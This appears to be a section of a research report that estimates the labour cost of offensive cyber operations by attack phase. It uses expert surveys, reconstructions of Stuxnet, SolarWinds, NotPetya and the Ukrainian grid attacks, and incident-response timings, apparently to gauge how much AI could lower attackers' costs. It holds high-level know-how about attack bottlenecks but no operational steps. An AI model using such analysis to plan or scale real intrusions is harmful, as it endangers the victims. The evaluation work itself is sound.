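Halstead and Righetti, of the research organization GovAI, surveyed experts and forecasters about the difficulty of creating worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread by themselves and damage data. They asked separately about developing an "elite exploit" and about doing everything else, assuming the attacker already had the exploit. An elite exploit works on widely used software, needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. In the survey's second round, four experts and thirteen forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance that various kinds of hackers could do each part within a year.

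The median expert gave a team of ten experienced hackers a 1% chance of developing the exploit and a 5% chance of carrying out the rest of the attack. The forecasters' medians were 25% and 50%. For a team of 100 state hackers, the experts' medians were 27% and 55%, and the forecasters' were 70% and 95%. Experts and forecasters both thought the exploit was the harder part, which agrees with the high share for weaponization in Google's survey. But for a state team of 1,000, all four medians were between 94% and 99%. An obstacle that stops a small team may hardly matter to a large one, so a single set of weights would not suit both.

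The agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it looks. Halstead and Righetti's respondents had read an earlier version of the report. For the teams of ten and of 100, Halstead and Righetti also moved their own estimates of the ability to develop exploits towards the respondents' answers, so those estimates don't independently confirm the answers. The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Some gave the team of 100 a 1–5% chance of developing the exploit, while several others put it above 50%. A lower chance of success also doesn't measure how many more days the work takes.

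The survey began in 2025, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Its forecasts of when AI would reach that level now look too cautious, but its estimates of what hackers could do at the time are still useful as a baseline. Expert studies that directly measure the uplift from AI address a different question. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses nine specialists' estimates of AI's effect.

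Researchers have seldom been able to check expert estimates against real attacks. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues did so in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*. They asked fifteen security experts how three factors affected an attacker's chance of running code on someone else's machine, then compared the answers with attacks in a cyber defence exercise. The estimates were "fairly inaccurate", even though the experts took part in the exercise themselves. Holm and colleagues also found that giving more weight to the more expert respondents would probably improve the result.

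The experts' errors in that exercise suggest that seniority and stated confidence are poor substitutes for a record of accurate estimates. They do not show how far off Google's estimates of working days are, because the experts in that exercise were estimating chances of success. Google could start building a record of its own experts' accuracy by timing them on a few of the tasks they estimated, such as adapting a known exploit or setting up a hidden control channel.

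## Cost reconstructions of Stuxnet, SolarWinds, NotPetya and the Ukrainian grid attacks

Google's experts estimated what it would take to repeat a famous attack. Other researchers start from what the attackers left behind and work back to what they must have spent. Most of these reconstructions use some version of one sum:

cost = people × time × wage + purchases + overheads

Forensic traces mostly show how long the work took. Programs often carry a compile time, which records when the code was turned into a runnable file, although attackers can forge it. Server logs and web address registrations date other parts of the work. The number of people is usually a guess based on the size and variety of the code, though indictments sometimes help. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya, the Ukrainian grid attacks and other operations.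 Six is a minimum, since prosecutors charge only the people they can identify. Wages are almost always assumed. Interviews with officials fill some gaps, but officials rarely explain what a figure covers.

Delivery, exploitation, installation, and command and control all involve the victim's machines, so investigators can often date them. Actions on objectives are easy to date when something breaks but harder when the intruders only copy files. Reconnaissance and weaponization, the two phases that Google's experts most often rated as bottlenecks, leave the least physical evidence. Reconnaissance by spies or through public documents leaves almost nothing on the network, and weaponization happens on the attackers' own computers, so investigators see only the product.

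Evidence of abandoned work is even harder to find. Rebecca Slayton notes in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts and dead ends. She had hoped exercises might provide this data, so she asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's annual defence exercise how many attempts a breach took. The organizers did not count attempts because recording each one would have distracted the people making it. The organizer also thought the exercise was too artificial to be a good source of data.

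### Two estimates for Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that the United States and Israel built to sabotage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Security companies discovered it in mid-2010. It spread through flaws in Windows, several of them zero-days, and did damage only where it found particular Siemens industrial controllers. Natanz was not connected to the internet, so the worm had to get in on removable media or equipment. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a 2025 paper, credits it with damaging nearly 1,000 centrifuges. That number began as an inference. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) noted that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage rate would explain.

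Patrick Malone, a US Army major, estimated the cost in a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, added up these items:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten people for four years, at $87,644 a year each | $3,506,000 |
| Computing infrastructure | $242,000 |
| One centrifuge for testing | $20,000 |
| Secrecy, at 25% of the above | $942,000 |
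| Total | $4,710,000 |

The wage is the midpoint of advertised US government salaries for information security. The 25% for secrecy comes from a memoir about Lockheed's classified aircraft projects. Malone took the four years, 2006 to 2010, from press accounts of the operation. Using the compile times of the three known versions (June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010) would have produced a much shorter period. He quotes researchers at the security company Symantec, who thought a core team of five to ten had needed six months, not counting managers, testers or the people who built a copy of the target. That is 2.5 to 5 person-years, compared with Malone's 40.

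His total depends heavily on the wage. At the $500,000 salary Google used in its survey, 40 person-years cost $20 million instead of $3.5 million.

The single centrifuge is the least plausible item in Malone's estimate. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, analysed the worm's code and described two ways of damaging the centrifuges, by changing the speed of the rotors and by raising the gas pressure inside the machines. In *To kill a centrifuge*, he calls the pressure attack the bigger and much more complex of the two. In a passage that Schneier (2013) reproduced in *More on Stuxnet*, Langner estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, and that most of that went on the pressure attack. He thought the pressure attack required a working copy of a centrifuge cascade running on real uranium gas. A cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges.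 Including that many at Malone's price of $20,000 each raises the total to $8.8 million, excluding the uranium, the building and the nuclear engineers.

Getting the centrifuges to run was also expensive. According to RANE's *The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance* (2011), citing *New York Times* reporting, American and British scientists failed to get this type of centrifuge working properly, and the Israelis managed it at their Dimona nuclear site only with great difficulty. The failed attempts left no trace in the worm. The CIA had been working on a way to damage Iran's machines since at least 2004.

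Malone's largest omission is intelligence. He mentions extensive reconnaissance of the target but has no entry for it. Intelligence is central to Slayton's cost-benefit analysis in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), where she argues that attackers lose much of their advantage when the target is physical equipment instead of an information network. Her Belfer Center brief on the same analysis calls intelligence "the great expense" of Stuxnet. The attackers needed unwritten knowledge, including the methods and settings for controlling the pressure in Iran's centrifuges. Skilled labour dominated the costs on both sides: people who find zero-days, administrators who defend systems, and nuclear engineers who know how enrichment works and how to disrupt it.

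Slayton concludes that Stuxnet's attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. She describes these as retrospective, order-of-magnitude estimates and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such figures are.

### Why the two estimates disagree

Malone reached the opposite conclusion, that Iran spent about $7.30 for every dollar the attackers spent. His estimate of Iran's costs is $34.3 million, which is in the tens of millions, like Slayton's. The conclusions differ almost entirely because of the attackers' costs. Slayton's total for the attackers is at least twenty times Malone's because it covers the wider intelligence operation as well as the software project that Malone priced.

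The agreement about Iran is partly luck, because Malone's figure is rough and covers more than computer security. He made three rough estimates of Iran's annual nuclear budget: $224 million from the American ratio of nuclear spending to national income, $826 million from Iran's military spending, and $270 million from a remark by President Ahmadinejad. He then assumed that Iran spent 7.8% of the average on protecting the programme, the same share as the US nuclear security agency. The result includes guards and fences, which he included deliberately because physical and computer defences both mattered at Natanz.

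His ratio therefore compares four years of attack with one year of defence, and a software budget with the security of a whole nuclear programme. Both choices can be undone with figures in the thesis. The American agency spent $25.3 million of its $769.8 million security budget, or 3.3%, on information security. Applying that proportion to Iran gives these results:

| Defences counted | Defence spending per attacker dollar, one year | Four years |
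|---|---|---|
| All nuclear security | $7.30 | $29 |
| Information security only | $0.24 | $0.96 |

If the attack cost $4.7 million, the defender may have spent 29 times as much as the attacker or a quarter as much, depending on the period counted. Even with the right period, the comparison would be flawed because Iran would have paid for most of those guards and administrators without Stuxnet. Malone's ratio of 424 to 1 for the 2007 attacks on Estonia has the same problem. He concedes that the Stuxnet operation's budget is classified and that his assumptions about Iran may bias the result.

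Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, accepts that Stuxnet was an enormous operation against a cheaply isolated plant, but thinks it is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that it deserves study because many governments want to carry out similar sabotage. Both can be right, because Stuxnet is useful evidence about precise sabotage of machinery but poor evidence about intrusions in general. An evaluator could use it to weight the phases of that kind of sabotage without letting it affect the weights for intrusions in general.

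### What the billion-dollar figures include

Public estimates of Stuxnet's cost range from a few million dollars to $2 billion. SecurityWeek cites a report in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, put the development cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. In *Stuxnet*, Cluley, a veteran of the antivirus industry, found this hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone had calculated it. Mikko Hypponen of the security company WithSecure would accept an estimate of "dozens of millions", according to Cybersecurity Help's *Dutch engineer planted billion-dollar Stuxnet malware at Iran nuclear site*.

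Costin Raiu, who long headed research at Kaspersky, has given more than one estimate of Stuxnet's cost. IBTimes UK's *Cost of Developing Cyber Weapons Drops from $100M Stuxnet to $10K IceFog* reports his estimate of about $100 million for development. A reader's comment under Cluley's article, which is only second-hand evidence, quotes him later putting the worm at $20 million in 2005 dollars and the whole operation at $1 billion. If the comment is accurate, much of the public argument is about what to count as part of the operation. The count could also include the larger program around Stuxnet. Intelligence sources in the documentary *Zero Days*, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?*, described Stuxnet as a small part of Nitro Zeus, a plan to bring Iran to a halt that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and perhaps billions.

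The Stuxnet worm probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and the whole operation hundreds of millions. If the worm cost $20 million and the operation $200 million, writing and testing the worm would be 10% of the total and would barely count as a bottleneck by Google's definition. Most of the rest would be reconnaissance.

Some of the spending on Stuxnet belongs to no single phase. *De Volkskrant* reported that a Dutch agent, Erik van Sabben, got into Natanz while working undercover for a company installing equipment there. The newspaper said he hid the malware in a water pump, which Langner says is impossible, and one of its earlier reports had credited an Iranian engineer instead. Cluley points out that someone in van Sabben's position could have both gathered technical information and brought in the malware. An analyst could therefore assign the cost of recruiting him to either reconnaissance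 or delivery.

Cost probably didn't decide whether Stuxnet went ahead. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, and that Stuxnet set the programme back by less than three months. At that valuation, a three-month delay is worth $2.5 billion, so even an attack she considers relatively ineffective could have been well worth its cost.

### SolarWinds: one supplier, then a hundred victims

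In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence officers hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. SolarWinds and its investigators later published enough dates to follow the intruders' work closely.

| Date | Event | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Possible early probing, which the company disclosed in 2021 | Reconnaissance |
| September 4, 2019 | Earliest intrusion in the company's first timeline | Preparation at the supplier |
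| September 12 to November 4, 2019 | Intruders insert harmless test code into Orion | Weaponization |
| February 20, 2020 | Intruders compile the backdoor | Weaponization |
| March 26, 2020 | Customers can download the altered update | Delivery |
| About May 2020 | Intruders begin hands-on work at chosen victims, by Microsoft's estimate | Command and control, actions on objectives |
| June 4, 2020 | Intruders remove their tools from SolarWinds' build machines | Preparation at the supplier ends |
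| December 12, 2020 | The security company FireEye, itself a victim, alerts SolarWinds | Discovery |

Breaking into SolarWinds was an intrusion in its own right, with its own reconnaissance, exploitation and installation. The table counts all of it as weaponization because, from a later victim's point of view, it was preparation. A reconstruction from SolarWinds' point of view would give weaponization a much smaller share of the cost.

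The dates are reliable, but it is hard to estimate labour from them. The timeline shows almost nothing for the 108 days between the end of the test and the compiling of the backdoor. The intruders may have spent this time writing the backdoor or working on another target. If five to ten people worked full time for the 24 weeks from September 4 to February 20, the job took 600 to 1,200 person-days. At Google's rate of $2,000 a day, it cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million.

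Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered update, but the White House counted only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders went on to compromise. No public source gives the hours spent on each. If each victim took 20 to 60 working days, the work would total 2,180 to 6,540 days, or $4.4 million to $13.1 million. On these assumptions, work on the chosen victims accounted for 65% to 92% of the operation's total cost. This broadly agrees with the SolarWinds estimate in the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, whose averages imply that nearly all the cost lay in actions on objectives.

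The best-known public estimate is far higher. In February 2021 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told CBS that the company thought more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. He did not explain the calculation. A thousand people working full time from September 2019 to December 2020 would have cost about $640 million at Google's rate, and there would have been nine engineers for every chosen victim. The range of 2,180 to 6,540 days needs only about 15 to 45 people between May and December. Smith's number can't be used as a full-time headcount, but it could still be true if it counts everyone who contributed anything, including the people who wrote older tools and the analysts who read the stolen email. As a victim, Microsoft also had some reason to think its attacker was very large.

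The value of a saving depends on whether it applies to the work at the supplier or the work against its customers. The work at SolarWinds cost roughly $70 to $130 for each of the 18,000 customers it potentially gave access to. Making that work cheaper would hardly have changed the cost per victim, though it might have let a less capable group attempt the operation. The same group could have exploited more of the 18,000 if the later work against each customer had been cheaper.

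### NotPetya with and without its borrowed parts

NotPetya also reached its victims through a supplier, but the attackers didn't need operators to work on individual victims. On June 27, 2017, it spread from companies in Ukraine to computers around the world. It was disguised as ransomware but scrambled data beyond recovery. US officials later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. Researchers at the security company ESET found a backdoor in updates released on April 14, May 15 and June 22. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's EternalBlue exploit on April 14 too, so the attackers already controlled M.E.Doc's updates when the exploit became public. Unless they had obtained EternalBlue privately, they had at most 74 days to build it into their worm. The work of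 getting into M.E.Doc had started earlier and could have taken any length of time.

A team of five working through those 74 days would have put in about 265 working days, worth $530,000. This is closer to a minimum than a best guess because it leaves out the original break-in at M.E.Doc. Most of the other parts came ready-made. The worm stole passwords with code based on Mimikatz, a free tool, and its disk-scrambling code came from Petya, an existing ransomware program. Once released, the worm spread by itself, so each further victim cost the attackers nothing.

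Without the leak, the attackers would have had to write an exploit of the same quality. Halstead and Righetti's range of one to five person-years comes to $500,000 to $2.5 million at Google's rate. That would raise the total from about $0.5 million to between $1 million and $3 million, and the exploit would account for 49% to 83% of it. Defense One's *The Invisible Costs of Cyber Weapons* (2016) contrasts software with tanks, which generally cost more to produce than to research and develop. For cyber weapons, research and development is nearly the whole cost, so a group that inherits a finished exploit avoids almost all of what it cost to make.

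However, the attackers might not have paid for EternalBlue. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw in March 2017, and NotPetya could still reach patched machines with stolen passwords. Without the exploit, the attackers could have released a weaker worm for the original $0.5 million. It is hard to say how much weaker, because the exploit and stolen passwords often worked together. The worm needed to exploit only one unpatched machine to steal an administrator's password, which it could then use on patched machines.

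### Preparation time in Ukraine

Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence that also released NotPetya, carried out the Ukrainian grid attacks. On December 23, 2015, its hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies for up to six hours. Investigators concluded that the hackers had been inside the networks for at least six months. They used malware to get in, then cut the power by operating the companies' own control systems. On December 17, 2016, they attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv with malware that could send commands directly to the equipment, cutting power for a little over an hour.

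In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer uses these attacks to test a theory that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. He defines speed as the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with the number of targets. Control covers both the hacked system and the effects produced through it. Hackers rely on staying hidden inside systems designed by others, which takes time and care, so a gain in one of the three tends to mean a loss in the others. His evidence comes from interviews in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and forensic reports on five operations: interference in the 2014 election, the two power cuts, NotPetya, and BadRabbit, a smaller outbreak in October 2017.

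NotPetya fits the theory well, as it was intense and escaped its creators' control. The power cuts were slower and stayed within their targets, and their effects lasted hours. In *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, Maschmeyer (2024) then tested the theory on operations since Russia's full-scale invasion. Most fitted it. Hackers prepared simple data-wiping programs in a few weeks at most, and none of more than 20 such programs spread as NotPetya had. Four operations looked like exceptions. The table compares the three for which he gives a preparation time with the earlier attacks whose dates give at least a minimum preparation time.

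| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, December 2015 | At least 6 months | Outage of up to 6 hours | Kept to the targets |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | At least 74 days | Data destroyed worldwide | Lost |
| AcidRain, February 2022 | Probably over a year | Satellite modems permanently disabled | Spread to customers across Europe |
| UKRTelecom, March 2022 | 1 month | Over 80% of customers offline for nearly a day | Kept to the target |
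| Power grid, September 2022 | 2 months | Too small to separate from missile damage | Precise |

AcidRain, which cut satellite communications as the invasion began, supports the theory, since the long preparation produced a stronger effect and the hackers still could not contain it. The attack on UKRTelecom, a large internet provider, was fast, intense and controlled at the same time. Maschmeyer attributes this to the hackers' use of a login belonging to an employee in occupied territory, which meant they didn't need to find a flaw in the network. Counting only the hackers' hours would make this attack look very cheap, because the army had made the access possible by capturing the territory.

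The September 2022 grid attack is the hardest case for Maschmeyer's argument. Mandiant, the security company that investigated it, found that Sandworm needed only two months and used the control system's own functions instead of custom malware. Maschmeyer answers that the group already knew the MicroSCADA control software from its 2015 and 2016 attacks. He also doubts how much the attack achieved, because it coincided with missile strikes on the grid. Victor Zhora, a Ukrainian official involved in the investigation, told him it was unclear which had caused the outage.

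The explanation that the group relied on earlier knowledge is convincing, and it affects how to interpret "two months" as a measure of effort. Suppose the group needed 24 months to learn the control software and used that knowledge in three attacks. The third attack then took two months of work if the learning is excluded, or ten months if the learning is divided equally among the three attacks. A newcomer would need 26 months. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI could enable new groups to attack power grids needs the newcomer's figure, which can't be worked out from a timeline of the 2022 attack.

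The trilemma is a weaker theory than Maschmeyer's review suggests. He holds that the trade-off applies under a given set of circumstances, including the hackers' skill, and explains exceptions by better skill or help from insiders. Both explanations are reasonable, but with enough of them almost any fast and effective attack would fit the theory. This objection doesn't affect the point that matters most for costs, which is that insider access and knowledge from earlier attacks can each replace months of work.

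### Estimated costs by phase

The estimates below use a labour cost of $2,000 a day and combine phases that the evidence cannot separate. The figures for the grid attacks assume five people working full time for the known preparation period, since nobody has published a headcount.

| Campaign and phase | Evidence | Estimated cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stuxnet:** reconnaissance | Slayton's analysis, press reports of agents | $100 million or more | Low |
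| **Stuxnet:** weaponization | Code analysis, reported centrifuge tests, Raiu's estimates | $20 million to $100 million | Low |
| **Stuxnet:** delivery | Conflicting reports about an agent | Unknown, partly shared with reconnaissance | Very low |
| **Stuxnet:** exploitation to actions on objectives | Code that ran largely by itself | Small once the worm existed | Medium |
| **SolarWinds:** reconnaissance | Possible traces from January 2019 | Unknown | Very low |
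| **SolarWinds:** weaponization and delivery, including the break-in at the supplier | Dated events, assumed team of 5 to 10 | $1.2 million to $2.4 million | Low |
| **SolarWinds:** exploitation to actions on objectives at chosen victims | Victim count, assumed 20 to 60 days each | $4.4 million to $13.1 million | Low |
| **NotPetya:** reconnaissance and the original break-in at M.E.Doc | None before the first altered update | Unknown | Very low |
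| **NotPetya:** weaponization and delivery | Dated updates, assumed team of 5 | At least $0.5 million, plus $0.5 million to $2.5 million without the leaked exploit | Low |
| **NotPetya:** exploitation to actions on objectives | Worm that spread by itself | Close to zero per victim | High |
| **Grid, 2015:** all phases after entry | At least six months inside the networks | At least $1.3 million | Low |
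| **Grid, 2016:** all phases | Malware and date of the outage | Unknown, partly shared with 2015 | Very low |
| **Grid, 2022:** all phases | Mandiant's two-month timeline | $0.4 million, excluding earlier learning | Low |

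## Dwell time, breakout time and other timings from incident response

Mandiant's two-month figure for the 2022 grid attack came from one investigation. Companies that respond to break-ins also pool the timings from hundreds of cases and publish averages every year. Each average measures only the time between two events. The attackers may have spent that time working, waiting or breaking into somebody else's network, so the average is not a measure of their effort.

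### What starts and stops each clock

Most of these timings start when an attacker first gets in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is in a network before somebody detects the intrusion. It measures hand-off time from the first trace of any attacker to the first trace of a second group, even if that second trace is malware that nobody is operating yet. Two other security companies time specific steps. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, from first access to the intruder's move onto another system. Sophos (2025) measures how long attackers take to make their first attempt on Active Directory, the Windows service that controls accounts and permissions across a network.

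Time to exploit is measured per vulnerability rather than per victim. It runs from the release of a patch, or the public disclosure of the flaw, to the first known attack that exploits the flaw.

The timeline below shows all these timings in one invented ransomware attack. It uses typical 2025 figures where they exist, although they come from different companies' cases. It includes movement between machines in the actions on objectives phase, as Hutchins and colleagues do.

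| Time | Event | Phase | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day −90 | Two criminal groups agree to work together and start preparing | Reconnaissance, weaponization | None |
| Day −5 | A vendor patches a flaw in a device that lets staff connect from home, and the first group starts writing an exploit | Weaponization | Time to exploit starts |
| Day 0, 9:00:00 | The first group's script breaks into the victim's device | Delivery, exploitation | Time to exploit stops; all the others start |
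| Day 0, 9:00:22 | The script installs the second group's remote-access program | Installation, command and control | Hand-off time stops |
| Day 0, 9:29 | The second group moves to another computer | Actions on objectives | Breakout time stops |
| Day 0, 12:24 | The second group tries to take over Active Directory | Actions on objectives | Time to Active Directory stops |
| Day 3 | The second group starts copying files out | Actions on objectives | Time to data theft stops |
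| Day 5 | The second group encrypts the victim's computers and leaves a ransom note | Actions on objectives | Time to encryption and dwell time stop |

The groups prepare for 90 days, and the only timing that covers any of this preparation is time to exploit, which covers the last five days. In Google's survey, reconnaissance and weaponization together made up 55% of the cost of an average attack. If the experts' estimates are roughly right, incident-response timings leave out more than half of an attacker's costs.

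### Why long dwell times are hard to interpret

The median dwell time in Mandiant's data fell from 416 days in 2011 to a low of 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

Mandiant gives the size of its 2025 sample as more than 500,000 hours of investigation, not as a number of cases, but its published percentages fit a total of 412 cases. For example, the 41.5% of intrusions detected within a week would be 171 cases. The other dwell-time bands also convert to whole numbers, and all the bands add up to 412. By the same method, 54 of the cases involved ransomware.

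Median dwell time was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies. Introducing *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, attributed the overall rise to attackers' growing sophistication. The mix of cases probably mattered at least as much. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant encountered, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. That shift can raise the median even if no kind of attacker stays longer than before.

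Dwell time also depends on the defenders. In one of Mandiant's cases, a user downloaded a malicious copy of a popular program. The group behind it passed the access to a second group, which stole customer data and deployed ransomware. While the victim was still recovering, another fake download let the first group back in, and it passed the access to a different gang. The security team removed these intruders within two hours because it was already on alert, so the shorter dwell time doesn't show that the attack had become cheaper.

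Attackers do very different things during a long stay. Mandiant links some of the long dwell times in Asia to criminals who worked for months on reconnaissance inside the network before committing payment fraud. A North Korean IT worker spends the time holding down a job, to collect the salary for as long as possible. Suspected Chinese spies hide a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on equipment that cannot run standard security software, and dwell time in those cases averaged 393 days. The backdoor evidently worked for more than a year, but the spies could have used it every day or once a month. Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so investigators may not be able to tell when such an intrusion began.

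### Breakout times and the meaning of "65% faster"

CrowdStrike reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, and a fastest time of 27 seconds, when it announced its *2026 Global Threat Report*. It described the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024. Since speed is the inverse of time, the 2024 average must have been about 48 minutes (29 × 1.65), so the time fell by about 40%, not 65%.

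Twenty-seven seconds is hardly long enough for a person to look around an unfamiliar network and decide where to go, so the attackers had probably scripted the move beforehand. If so, they wrote the script during weaponization, before the timing began, and could reuse it on every later victim.

Sophos's figures also show intruders moving faster. The median time to a first attempt on Active Directory was 11 hours in the 2025 edition of its annual report. Sims reports 3.4 hours in a summary of the 2026 edition for *Security Matters*. That edition draws on 661 cases, according to ITECS's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026).

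### How a hand-off can take 22 seconds

Mandiant's median hand-off time fell by a factor of more than 1,300, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The figure covers only intrusions in which one group got in and another took over. These made up 4% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 and 9% in 2025, or about 37 cases in 2025 if that year's total was 412.

The hand-off became 1,300 times faster because the criminals changed how they do business. Previously, an initial access broker, who breaks into networks and sells the access to others, advertised each network on an underground forum and waited for a buyer. Now the two groups have often made a deal before the break-in. Some buyers advertise the kind of victim they want and typically offer 20–50% of the profits for access. Others have a standing partner that almost always supplies them. As soon as the partner's malware runs, it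 installs the second group's program, so the hand-off needs no human action.

The measured time begins only after the negotiating, the choice of malware, the testing and the work of luring victims, for instance by compromising websites and planting fake browser updates on them. A group can therefore give up as much as half its profits for access that is timed at 22 seconds.

A median can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that 18 of 37 hand-offs take seconds and 19 take hours, so the median is in hours. If just one of the slow hand-offs becomes automatic, the median drops to seconds, although the other 18 still take hours.

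Even after a quick hand-off, the second group may wait to start work, because it can leave its program in place and come back later. In one case from 2025, 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the hand-off, and about 45 more before anybody operated the malware by hand. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the time from infection to the first hands-on activity as 70 minutes, but it should be about 115.

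### Time to data theft and encryption

Figures for the last phase are less complete. CrowdStrike describes an intrusion in which data exfiltration began within four minutes of first access, but this is a single case and presumably an extreme one.

For encryption, the closest figure in *M-Trends 2026* is the dwell time in ransomware cases where the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note. The median was five days in 2025, compared with nine for all ransomware cases. These dwell times may leave out the start of some intrusions. In 30% of the ransomware cases where Mandiant could identify how the intrusion began, the attackers used access that another group had gained earlier. Mandiant's data on the malware used in ransomware attacks exclude everything before that hand-off, and its dwell times may too.

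Attackers probably spend some of the five days waiting. Sims reports that Sophos found attackers launched 88% of ransomware and carried out 79% of data theft outside business hours. But if business hours are ten hours a day from Monday to Friday, 70% of the week falls outside them, so attackers who ignored the time would still launch about 70% of their ransomware then. The gap between 70% and 88% suggests that some gangs wait until the office is empty. For data theft the gap is only nine points, and it would shrink to about three with an eight-hour working day.

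### How time to exploit can be negative

Mandiant reports that the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. The clock starts when the vendor releases a patch. Attackers who use a zero-day strike before then, so their time counts as negative. Suppose that attackers first exploit eight flaws 10 days after the patch and two others 75 days before it. The mean is

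(8 × 10 − 2 × 75) / 10 = −7 days

even though the attacks on most of the flaws came after the patch. A few long-running zero-days can therefore make the average negative without anybody writing exploits faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used as zero-days.

Other companies' figures are positive because they measure something else. Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, found that the time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*. More than 80% of the exploited flaws in Flashpoint's database are n-days, flaws that were already public but that the victims had not patched. Rapid7, another security company, measures the time until the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited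 vulnerabilities, which CISA does only after somebody has noticed an attack. Cyber Daily gives the median and mean for Rapid7's data.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch to first exploitation, mean | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (estimated) |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure to exploitation | 745 days (2020) | 44 days |
| Rapid7 | Disclosure to listing by CISA, median | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days |
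| Rapid7 | Disclosure to listing by CISA, mean | 61 days (2024) | 28.5 days |

Rapid7's mean is almost six times its median, so a minority of slow cases must account for most of the total time. Rapid7 (2026) also confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

CrowdStrike's 42% figure for zero-days needs care because the company has described the same research in two ways. In its press release, CrowdStrike states that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. In a blog post published the same day, it states that the number of zero-days exploited before disclosure rose 42% in a year. Only the first version would show how often attackers exploit vulnerabilities before disclosure.

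The cost of weaponization depends on how much of the work remained when the clock started. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software through one flaw before the patches of July 2025, and Mandiant's colleagues at Google saw three more groups use it afterwards. Somebody had to find the flaw before the first attacks, and none of the timings cover that period. The later groups could study the patch or copy the earlier attacks, which is usually much less work. In its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, CrowdStrike found that groups linked to China exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of the release of a proof of concept, a public demonstration that an attack works. By then, somebody else had done much of the work of writing the exploit.

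### What these timings can support

When a phase is short, its duration limits how much labour it can take. A team of five working through the average 29-minute breakout would put in at most 2.4 person-hours, which would cost about $600 at Google's rate of $2,000 for an eight-hour day. So for criminals like those in CrowdStrike's sample, the live work between getting in and reaching a second computer is cheap, and AI can't save them much on it per victim. Greater speed could still help them if it lets them finish before the defenders respond.

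The same calculation is almost useless for a long stay, because dwell time doesn't show how much the attackers worked. Five people working full time during a 122-day intrusion would put in about 436 person-days, at a cost of $870,000, but they could also have spent only an hour a week checking that the backdoor still worked.

Trends over several years are informative when a company keeps measuring the same thing in the same kind of case, which happens less often than one might expect. Sophos's median dwell time fell from four days to two in its 2025 report because the company added cases from networks it monitors for customers, as SecurityBrief UK notes. The 2026 figure of three days is higher than the 2025 figure, although Sims describes it as a decline. CrowdStrike's threat hunting report counted only intrusions that people carried out by hand until the 2026 edition, which added automated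 attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

Even a consistent trend does not identify its cause. CrowdStrike credits AI with speeding up attacks. Mandiant also sees attackers using AI to save time, but does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Better scripts and deals made in advance would shorten the same times, so an evaluator should not treat the fall in breakout time as a measure of uplift from AI.

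A phase's share of the elapsed time is not its share of the cost. In the invented ransomware attack, the phases from delivery to command and control take the first 29 minutes. Actions on objectives takes the rest of the five days, so it would get 99.6% of the weight, compared with a mean share of 17.6% in Google's survey. Published medians also can't be added or subtracted, because they come from different sets of victims. Subtracting CrowdStrike's 29 minutes from Mandiant's 14 days does not give the typical time that intruders spend in a network after breaking out.

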